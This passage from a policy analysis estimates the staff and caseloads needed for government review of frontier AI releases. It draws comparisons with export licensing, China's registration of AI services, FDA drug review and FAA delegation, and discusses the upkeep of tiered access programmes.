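Reviewing every release from five developers would take about as many people as the British institute's whole technical staff. CAISI cannot do that with its present budget of $10 million. Reviewing one release in four would take 24 testers, nearly everyone that budget could pay for, and leave almost nobody to build new tests.

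The workload would also vary from week to week. If Google's releases came at random times at the same average rate, officials would have five or more under review at once about 10% of the time. Real releases are probably more clustered, because developers respond to each other's launches. An office staffed for the average workload would miss its deadlines or test less thoroughly when several strong models arrived together.

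Skipping minor updates would save staff time, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor. Some updates make a model more capable, as when an updated Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower simulation that the original had failed. A short screening test for every release would catch some of these improvements, though short tests are also the most likely to underestimate a model's capabilities.

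A government could review the few releases a year that are large jumps case by case, with a budget closer to Britain's than to CAISI's. Approving every release would take a much bigger office or much shallower reviews.

### Approving customers once or for every model

At its autumn pace, Google would make about 30 releases a year. If officials decided whether to approve each of 150 customers for every release, they would make 4,500 decisions a year for one developer, or about 18 every working day.

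At four hours each, 4,500 decisions would take 18,000 hours, which is the work of only about ten full-time officials. At two days each, they would need 40 officials. With only 20 customers per model, roughly the number in the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, there would be 600 decisions. With 2,000 organisations per model, about as many as OpenAI's verified programme had by September, there would be 60,000.

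Almost all of this work is repetition. If officials instead approved each of the 150 customers for all later models and rechecked them once a year, they would make 150 decisions instead of 4,500, or 97% fewer. If five developers used the same list, the reduction would exceed 99%. Officials could still ask for a fresh check before the release of an unusually dangerous model.

The US already makes customer-by-customer decisions on a large scale through export licences. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the June order against Fable 5, handled 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023. It took 38 days on average and denied about 2%. At that rate, it had almost 4,000 applications open at any given time. One developer's 4,500 AI decisions would add about 12% to the bureau's fiscal 2023 caseload, and five developers' would add about 59%.

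BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, and must normally decide on an application or escalate any dispute over it within 90 days. AI customers could rarely wait that long. Even a 38-day decision would have made an organisation miss the entire GPT-5.6 Sol preview. Turmoil inside the bureau can also stall the process, as it did in the summer of 2025, when it left thousands of applications waiting.

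Export officials have long used standing approvals to reduce their workload. A licence normally lasts four years, and a "validated end-user" can receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew that status from the Chinese factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel in 2025, it expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

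An export licence is different because it names particular goods, and a chipmaking machine is the same in its fourth year as in its first. A four-year approval for a developer's models could cover more than 100 releases, the last of them far more capable than the first, so a standing approval for AI access is riskier in what it covers. But it is safer in that it can be ended quickly. A developer can cut off a customer's access within minutes, while BIS can't easily get a machine back from China.

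The 2% denial rate understates the effect of licensing, since exporters don't apply for licenses they have no hope of getting. Still, if officials would object to only a few customers in a hundred, replacing approval of each customer with a right to object within a few days would keep most of the benefit and spare both sides most of the work.

### China's registration of AI services

China already requires something like approval before launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about one per working day. The total had passed 600 by the end of 2025.

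In China, the company does much of the testing. Under the country's 2024 technical standard, it must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Provincial officials check the application before it goes to the national regulator, which may run its own tests.

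Companies have described waiting for months and getting little explanation when they fail. If the average wait in 2024 was four months, officials had about 80 services under review at once, far more than the 12 models in the busiest case above. This suggests that a large state can run an approval system for AI.

But the Chinese test is much easier to run. An official can judge in a minute or two whether an answer about a political event is acceptable, whereas testing whether a model can break into a hardened network takes a purpose-built network and perhaps hours of computing for each attempt. The standard measures what a service says to ordinary users far better than what an attacker could do with that service.

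China's registration system also leaves gaps that would matter for security. It covers only services offered to the public in China, so a company can use a model internally or sell access abroad without registering it. It also doesn't stop a developer from posting a model's files online, which is how GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached attackers and defenders everywhere.

China approves a model once and reuses the result. A company that builds a product on an already registered model usually needs only a simpler local registration, and 105 products had one by the end of 2024. The same approach would suit American companies that build tools on GPT or Claude, but it works less well for new versions of those models.

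### Drug review and the problem of constant change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of a regulator that makes companies prove a product is safe before they sell it. Its drug centre approved 50 new medicines in 2024. After a 60-day initial check, the agency aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the application is urgent. The whole process therefore takes about a year for a standard application and about eight months for an urgent one.

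A one-year review is too slow for a frontier model. At its autumn pace, Google would release about 30 more models before the first decision, and attackers would probably have an equally capable open-weight model for the last six months of the review. The FDA can review drugs slowly because a drug's molecule stays the same during the review and for decades afterwards. Its reviewers also mostly study evidence from years of trials that the company has already run, whereas officials reviewing a frontier model have to produce much of the evidence themselves.

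Two parts of the drug system would transfer better, starting with how the FDA pays for reviews. In fiscal 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a new drug application that included clinical data. At that price, a single developer submitting thirty models a year would pay $129 million, more than the British institute's budget. A much smaller fee, charged only for covered models, could still pay for a lot of testing. Small companies would find it harder to afford, so Congress would probably want to reduce it for them, as it has for small drug firms.

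The FDA also sorts changes to approved drugs by risk. A company must get approval before it makes a major change to how it produces a drug. For many moderate changes, the company notifies the agency and can proceed after 30 days unless the agency objects. It reports minor changes in an annual report. An AI regulator could similarly require a full review for a newly trained model, a few days' notice for extra training, and a later report for a small fix.

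Drug companies have decades of experience in judging which manufacturing changes affect patients, but nobody can yet use the amount of extra training to predict how much better a model will become at hacking. An AI version of these categories would need the screening test described above, because the developer's description of a change wouldn't be enough.

### Letting the developer's own people do the checking

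The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) solved its staffing problem by authorising manufacturers' employees to check aircraft designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than officials do, and delegating to them lets the FAA concentrate on the riskiest parts. Without them, it would need thousands more engineers.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how government approval can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, relying on one sensor at a time. After an early safety assessment, Boeing let the software move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

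About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency, and the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. Congressional investigators found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work reported perceiving potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

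AI testing already depends heavily on delegation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims rest on the developer's own tests or on evaluators the developer selects. It proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators so that they don't depend on the companies they assess. Several of the bills before Congress would also delegate work to private auditors.

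This could let a small office cover more releases, but only if the office can check the auditors' work. The FAA's 45 people proved too few to oversee one manufacturer, and CAISI's budget would pay for 28 people to oversee at least five developers. They would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests themselves and choose which ones without telling the developer. The audit would also have to reopen after any significant change to the model. In the MAX case, the officials had assessed a weaker version of the software than the one Boeing shipped, and AI developers change their models far more often.

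Aviation engineers can also work from a century of accidents and agreed limits on how often a part may fail, and bad weather doesn't adapt to exploit an aircraft's weak point. AI auditors have to use tests that may be out of date within months to estimate how a model will perform against people who are deliberately trying to get around its safeguards.

### The upkeep of tiered access

Tiered access needs staff too, though the developer employs most of them. Someone has to vet applicants, check that members follow the rules, revoke access when people leave, and investigate leaks.

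Vetting is the easiest part to automate, while audits are harder. A signed attestation of the kind Anthropic collects is quick to collect but proves little. Auditing each member of a 2,000-organisation programme for five days a year would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 auditors. Auditing a random tenth of the members each year would take four or five auditors, and every member would still know it could be chosen.

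The developer has to keep removing users who no longer qualify for access. If 200 organisations each have 25 users and 15% of those users change jobs in a year, it has to close 750 accounts, about three every working day. It relies on the organisations to report most departures. Anthropic's seven-day limit on access keys helps, because a copied key soon stops working.

A leak is the hardest event to plan for. At an invented rate of one leak a year per 100 organisations, a programme with 200 members would have about two a year. Staff can cut off an intruder within minutes of noticing one, but outsiders were still using Mythos more than two weeks after getting in. Finding out what happened takes longer. The British institute contained its July incident within an hour, but it spent days reading through the runs and was still publishing explanations of the models' behaviour in late October.

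The work of vetting testers once grows with the number of testers, whereas the work of approving each tester for each model grows with the number of testers times the number of models. If a developer releases models twice as often, a government using case-by-case approval has twice as many approvals to make, while the list of vetted testers stays the same length.

Under tiered access, the developer has a reason to be lenient because it pays for the checks and loses a customer whenever a tester fails. A government could guard against this by auditing the developer's list without taking it over. Officials could review 100 membership files a year at each of five developers, spending half a day on each to see why the member was admitted and whether anyone had checked it since. This would take 250 working days a year, or one to two staff, which even CAISI could probably spare.
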